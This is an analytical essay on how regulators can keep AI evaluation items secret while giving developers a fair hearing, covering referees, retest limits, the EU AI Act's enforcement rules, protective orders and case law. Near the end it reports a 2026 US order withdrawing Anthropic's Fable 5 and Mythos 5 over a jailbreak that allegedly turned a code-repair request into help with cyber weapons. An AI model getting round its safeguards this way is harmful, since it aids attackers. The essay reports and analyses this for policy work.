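A referee is an expert outside the custodian's staff who can see the disputed items and rescore the model's stored answers. Rescoring sends nothing new to the developer, but it works only if the model received a sound question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a faulty grader for one problem and an error in the statement of another, both from January 2026. Epoch could regrade the answers it had kept for the first problem, but it had to rerun the second on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier.

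The referee should answer each question before seeing the key or the model's reply, because people easily talk themselves into an answer they have already seen. It should also examine items the model passed, since reviewing only the 23 failures in the example could raise the score but never lower it. If it also checked 23 of the 177 passes and found one undeserved, the full 177 might contain about eight, although one case is very thin evidence. Because a few items could change the result, the referee would do better to review all 200.

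A model's disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence that the key is wrong, even if many other models give the same answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity tests that flagged questions where at least half the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Of about 1,000 flagged questions, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%.

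Referees also differ in how strict they are. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 pairs of chatbot replies from a test that labels the better reply in each pair. One AI referee confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three referees agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38. In the 200-item example, whether the regulator requires a majority or unanimity could decide whether the model passes, so it has to choose the rule in advance. It should also avoid using commercial AI models as referees, since their developers would receive the questions and answer keys.

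The regulator could recruit referees from an allied country's testing institute or a federally funded research centre. The regulator and the developer could agree on a list of names beforehand, and the fee should not depend on the verdict. The developer would learn how many marks the referee changed, in which direction and for what general reason. Each referee is another person who could leak the test.

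### Why the regulator has to limit retests

A model with a true accuracy of 88.5% still has about a 30% chance of getting 180 or more right on a fresh set of 200 questions. If its developer can retest until the model passes, the chance of passing rises to about 50% after two attempts and 83% after five. Each fresh retest uses up 200 reserve items, worth $100,000 at $500 each. Retests on the same items save money, but they expose the items further and allow adaptive reuse.

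Adding the retest score to the first score removes most of the advantage of a second attempt. After a failed test, the developer could have one retest on 200 new items and would need 360 correct answers out of 400 across the two tests. A model that solves 88.5% of items would then pass about 35% of the time, only slightly more often than with a single test. If a referee finds that the custodian's error spoiled the first test, the regulator should discard that result and let the developer start again at no cost.

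## Protective orders, cleared counsel and closed proceedings

A referee can correct a wrong mark but does not argue the developer's case, so a developer facing a large fine will want its own lawyers and experts to examine the evidence. That evidence may include test items the regulator hopes to use again. *Access to the file* is the right of a party facing a sanction to see the evidence the authority holds. Courts have spent decades trying to reconcile this right with secrecy, and in July 2026 the European Commission adopted rules on it for AI models.

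### The EU procedure, article by article

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies false information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access to its model. A bad test score is not an offence in itself, but a secret test could supply evidence of a breach, for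 example by showing that a developer had left a serious biological risk unaddressed.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under Article 2, the Commission can demand access to the model through the API, or to the source code, weights and servers. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the Commission's work, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Other evaluators have to negotiate for this. The Commission would still need some way to check that every log was off.

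Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations for it. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. SecureBio, for instance, writes biological tests for the AI Office and is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, so the Commission would have to consider that work before appointing SecureBio to test a model. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

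If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings under Article 5 and sends the developer its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may not exceed 50 pages, but annexes that only supply evidence don't count towards the limit, so a developer could attach a long technical report on the test.

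Article 8 gives access to the file at two levels. The company receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see every document on the file in full, under terms the Commission sets. These advisers may not be employees of the company or pass on what they read, and the Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises. The terms closely resemble a *protective order*, a binding order that lets named people see confidential material and exposes them to a penalty if they disclose it, but the regulation itself specifies no penalty.

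Article 9 protects confidential information. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to identify the secrets in it, justify each claim of secrecy and provide a version with the secrets removed. If the Commission wants to disclose something despite an objection, it must give at least a week's notice.

A developer has the least protection at the start. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a *prima facie* finding (one based on a first look at the evidence). Under Article 8, the developer gets no access to the file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it could lose months of sales before its lawyers see any test items.

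### Could the Commission withhold the test items?

The Commission could almost certainly withhold live questions and answer keys from the company's own staff because they are confidential information. The company would receive documents with those parts blacked out. It is less clear whether the company's outside experts could see the blacked-out parts.

Access to the items may depend on who owns them. Article 8(5) excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the scientific panel and other public bodies from the right of access. If the AI Office wrote the items, it could rely on this exclusion. If a contractor owns them and submitted them for the case, the outside experts should normally see them in full. The Commission could refuse only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to the contractor outweighed the items' importance to the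 developer's defence.

That balancing test refers to harm to the party that submitted the document, but not to harm to the public from dangerous knowledge or a spoilt test. Read literally, the regulation would let the Commission withhold a harmless chemistry question that it wrote more easily than a dangerous virology question that it borrowed. The AI Office could reduce this problem by buying full ownership of the questions it commissions, though a court might still ask whether they are internal documents.

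Article 8(5) does not stop the Commission from disclosing its own material if it needs to prove an infringement. The Commission may well have to do so, because a fine based on evidence that nobody on the developer's side has seen would be vulnerable in court.

### What the EU Charter requires

The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Commission directly. Article 41 gives everyone the right to see their file, to receive reasons for a decision, and to be heard before any individual measure is taken against them. It makes access to the file subject to "legitimate interests of confidentiality". Article 47 adds the right to an effective remedy before a court. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must be proportionate and leave their essence intact. The Commission may therefore keep some evidence secret, but it must tell a company why it is being fined.

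Competition law offers the closest guide to how courts might treat a fine based on a secret test. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice explained that if the Commission relies on an incriminating document it never showed the company, the court ignores that document and annuls the finding unless the remaining evidence supports it. If judges applied the same rule to an AI test, the Commission could keep its test items secret but could not use the score as evidence.

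Courts have let authorities withhold more evidence in security cases. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because it suspected him of supporting al-Qaeda. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the authority had to give him its reasons and consider his reply. Once he sued, it also had to show the court that at least one reason was specific enough and rested on evidence. If security prevented disclosure to Kadi, the judges could examine the evidence themselves, consider whether he could be given a summary instead, and take into account that he had been unable to answer it. If the authority withheld the evidence from the court as well, the judges would decide without it. They found the reasons against Kadi too vague or unproven and ruled in his favor.

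*ZZ* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to readmit for security reasons. The Court of Justice distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind it. A state may withhold evidence if strictly necessary, but it must always tell the person the essence of the grounds.

For an AI test, the grounds might be that a model gave usable help on 14 of 60 tasks about making a virus more transmissible, above the threshold of 10. The tasks, the answer keys and the model's replies would be the evidence. A company told only that its model "failed a biological evaluation" would probably have a good complaint under *ZZ*.

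Neither *Kadi II* nor *ZZ* involved a measurement, however. Judges can read an intelligence report and decide whether it supports an allegation, but few could tell whether the answer key for a virology question is right. They would need their own expert or one on the developer's side. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, so a developer that appeals risks paying more.

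### How other fields handle secret evidence

| Procedure | Who sees the secret material | Who argues about it | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade protective order | Approved lawyers and their consultants | The client's own lawyers | A public summary |
| *Detroit Edison* | A psychologist chosen by the union | The union, with the psychologist's advice | The psychologist's opinion |
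| *Ralls* | The government, and the court if necessary | The client, on unclassified evidence only | All the unclassified evidence |
| Classified Information Procedures Act | The judge, and sometimes cleared defence lawyers | Prosecutors, and the defence on what it has received | A summary or an admission of facts |
| UK special advocates | The judge and the special advocate | The special advocate | A gist, if the law requires one |

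American trade cases provide the most routine example. When domestic manufacturers complain that foreign rivals are selling at unfairly low prices, both sides give the government their costs, prices and customer lists. Each company files a full version and a public version, which may give approximate figures instead of exact ones. The other side's lawyers apply for access to the full version and sign the protective order. They write a confidential brief based on the secret figures, and their client reads a copy with the figures removed. When the case ends, the lawyers return or destroy the documents. The International Trade Commission can bar anyone who breaks the order from appearing before it for up to seven years.

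In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not exclude a company's in-house lawyers merely because they were employees. The test was whether they took part in competitive decisions such as pricing. The EU regulation excludes all employees. That seems wise for AI tests, since an in-house lawyer may advise on when to release a model.

Trade lawyers can do little with a rival's old prices once the case is over, but an expert competent to check an AI test could use what they learn to help train the next model. *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979, is a better comparison because the secret material in that case was itself a test its owner wanted to reuse.

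The power company Detroit Edison used aptitude tests to select workers for a skilled job. None of the applicants from the union's bargaining unit reached the required score, so the company gave the jobs to others. The union filed a grievance and asked for the questions and answer sheets. The company was willing to give them to a psychologist chosen by the union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ordered the company to give them directly to the union, but barred the union from copying them or showing them to employees.

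The Supreme Court ruled that the Board had gone too far. It doubted that anyone could effectively punish the union for a breach, and noted that the order did nothing to prevent accidental leaks. The dissenting justices thought the Board was entitled to strike the balance itself. Using a psychologist also has a drawback, because a psychologist who thinks a question is unfair may be unable to tell the union why without describing the question.

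*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, objected on national-security grounds, and President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell. A federal appeals court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. It said Ralls had a right to know about the planned decision, see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. The court did not question the president's judgement on security or give Ralls access to classified evidence.

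This limits how much *Ralls* could help a developer that disputes its score on the classified US benchmark. An agency would have to hand over the unclassified parts, perhaps including the model's settings and the general scoring rule, but it could withhold all the tasks by classifying them. The developer would also have to show that the designation took away something it legally owned, which is hard when the scheme is voluntary.

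Another appeals court went slightly further in *Al Haramain v. Treasury*, a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the government had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have considered offering an unclassified summary of its secret evidence or showing the evidence to *cleared counsel*, a lawyer approved to see material that the client may not. But the court found that this failure had not changed the outcome.

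The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 covers criminal trials, in four steps:

1. Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, for permission to remove classified details from the evidence they hand over. They may offer a summary or admit the relevant facts instead.
2. The defence has to give notice of any classified information it plans to reveal at trial.
3. The judge decides what is relevant. A summary can replace the original only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.
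4. If no summary is good enough and the government still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss charges or decide an issue against the government.

Defence lawyers object mainly to the first step, because a judge who hears only the prosecution may not recognise what would help the defendant. The fourth step would work well for AI tests. If a regulator refuses to show an item to anyone on the developer's side, it should remove that item from the score.

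### When the advocate can no longer ask the client

A British special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents a person's interests in the closed part of a hearing. The advocate first talks freely with the person and their ordinary lawyers, then reads the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more and challenges the evidence that remains secret.

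The most serious problem with this system is the ban on communication. Suppose the secret evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 May. He might have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him. The advocate can request permission to put a question to him, but the government sees the request and can oppose it, so the request may reveal a line of defence. Special advocates have also complained of late disclosure and difficulty finding their own expert witnesses. In 2011, many of them told the government that the procedure was inherently unfair.

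The House of Lords partly addressed the problem in *AF (No 3)* in 2009. AF was a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted where he could go and whom he could meet. The judges held that he had to be told enough about the allegations (a *gist*) to give his special advocate effective instructions. If the case against him rested entirely or decisively on secret evidence and he was told only general claims, the hearing was unfair, however strong that evidence was. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because he felt bound by a European Court of Human Rights ruling that he thought was wrong.

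The duty does not apply to every kind of case. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold a gist from an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance. A company that lost sales because of a secret test might therefore have a weaker claim to a gist than a person under curfew.

Under the ban on communication, an advocate who sees 15 strange failures can't ask the AI developer about them, and so could miss a good explanation. Only the developer's engineers may know, for example, that the model cuts off replies at a certain length, or that a particular setting makes it write chemical names in an unusual form.

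### A model protective order for an AI test

A workable protective order for AI tests could let the developer's lawyer stay in contact with the client, as trade lawyers do, let an outside expert examine the test, as proposed in *Detroit Edison*, and give the developer the gist of the case against it, as in *AF (No 3)*. The order would apply whenever an authority proposes a fine or a delay based on a secret test.

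1. **Gist.** The company receives the subject of the test, the score with its uncertainty, the threshold, the model version and settings, and a description of each kind of failure.
2. **Readers.** The company names one outside lawyer and two outside technical experts. The custodian can object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and a judge settles any dispute. Readers of classified items need clearance.
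3. **Reading room.** The readers work on an offline machine at the custodian's premises. They see the items that counted against the model, with the keys, the replies and the marks, and can rerun the scorer. They leave phones and other devices outside.
4. **Notes.** All notes stay in the room. The custodian destroys them after the final appeal.
5. **Questions to the company.** The experts may send written questions to the company's engineers through a gatekeeper who does not work for the officials bringing the case. The gatekeeper mixes in decoy questions so that the engineers can't tell which details matter.
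6. **Argument.** The lawyer files a confidential brief on the individual items and a public version that reports only the number and type of faults. Items that the custodian refuses to show do not count towards the score.
7. **Later work.** For two years, the experts may not write training data or tune models for any developer in the same subject. The lawyer may keep the company as a client but may not advise on how it trains or tests its models.
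8. **Penalties.** A reader who leaks pays a fixed sum and loses the right to take part in later cases. A company that uses leaked items fails the test.

The gatekeeper removes one of the special advocates' main complaints, because the officials on the other side never see the questions. Decoys don't work perfectly, since engineers who receive ten questions about virology can tell that the dispute concerns virology, but they already know that from the gist.

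The company's experts see only the items that counted against the model, because the authority's own experts can check the rest. If a model failed 23 items in a 200-item test, the order reveals 23 questions instead of 200. A random sample would be a poor substitute, because if three wrong answer keys changed the result, a sample of 40 of the 200 items would miss all three about half the time.

Clause 7 is stricter than the EU regulation. Under the regulation, if the Commission's approved readers go to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they only have to report the move and give assurances that they no longer have the documents and will keep the contents confidential. Before using a clause like this, the Commission would have to check whether it is allowed to add an outright ban to its terms.

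### Too few experts, and no way to forget

The order might fail for lack of experts. Suppose 40 people in a country can check hard virology questions, and half already work for developers or wrote items for the regulator. If there are four disputes a year and each uses two new experts, a two-year ban would bar 16 of the remaining 20 at any time. Many experts would also refuse, because a few days in a reading room pay much less than work on training data.

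A standing panel of four experts on retainer could serve in every dispute, with each company choosing two. If each expert has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one leak falls from about 15% with 16 experts to about 4% with four. But experts who depend on the panel for their income may hesitate to criticise the authority that approves its members. An independent body could pay them from a levy on developers, and the panel could recruit from allied countries.

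Even with the panel, an expert who has spent a week with 23 questions will remember what they were about. Destroying notes removes only an exact copy. American patent courts face the same problem with lawyers who read a rival's technical secrets and later draft patents in that field. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted that even honest lawyers may use such knowledge unintentionally, and allowed judges to bar them from that work for a time. The judge must fit the ban to the risk, so a lawyer who only handles court cases may avoid it. The same reasoning supports treating the lawyer and the technical experts differently in clause 7.

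The custodian can retire any ordinary items the experts have seen, as it can when an employee leaves. Replacing 23 items at $500 each costs $11,500, which is small compared with a fine of millions. The experts will still know something about the evaluator's methods, and the ban has to cover that knowledge.

Retiring the questions may be an even smaller loss than this suggests. If the evaluator ran the test through an ordinary API, the developer's server has already received the questions, and the custodian should already have planned not to use them on that company's later models. Showing them to the company's expert then mainly reveals the answer key. The protective order matters most if the test ran in an enclave, or with the logs switched off under Article 2, because the reading room may then be the first place where anyone on the developer's side sees the questions.

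Retiring test items does not help with hazardous items, which stay dangerous after use, or with unpublished software flaws, which are expensive to replace. The custodian could leave a few of these out of the score from the start and base its decision on items it is willing to show. If the whole case depends on such items, the custodian should limit access to cleared experts who already work with this kind of material, even though many of these experts will have ties to the government.

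### What the government told Anthropic about Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 a US government order took two AI models off the market without any of these procedures. The evidence was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, rather than a secret test set. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

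Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It concluded that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

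The government's supporters described the same events very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

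Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country. It gave Anthropic a legal basis without connecting it to any facts, such as which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

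Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI and said other departments had not reviewed the order because such letters do not require their review. If CAISI wrote an assessment before 12 June, Anthropic's statement does not indicate that the company had received it.

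The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

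Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* claims blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though the company maintains that the technique only ever allowed routine defensive work. In a dispute about safeguards, unlike one about a model's abilities, officials who want a quick repair have to show the company at least the jailbreak itself, because a developer can't block one that it hasn't seen.

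The known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay also expresses doubt that letting a foreigner type questions into a model counts as exporting it. A customer that has never seen any secret evidence can still make arguments of this kind, because they don't depend on it.

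Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case once its access returned. As a result, no judge ruled on the order or the evidence behind it. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. If it had sued, it would have faced an extra obstacle, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. The company could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, and *Ralls* would have given it a basis to demand the unclassified evidence.

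Other restrictions come from government requests, and a company that agrees to one has no order to challenge in court. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary scheme.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create an expert body to evaluate models and, separately, a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. The government would have to give written reasons, meet strict time limits, keep its measures proportionate and bear the burden of proof, and courts could review its decisions. For developers, the written reasons and time limits may matter more than the right to sue, because the Fable restrictions lasted 19 days and a court could easily need longer just to decide who may see the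 evidence.
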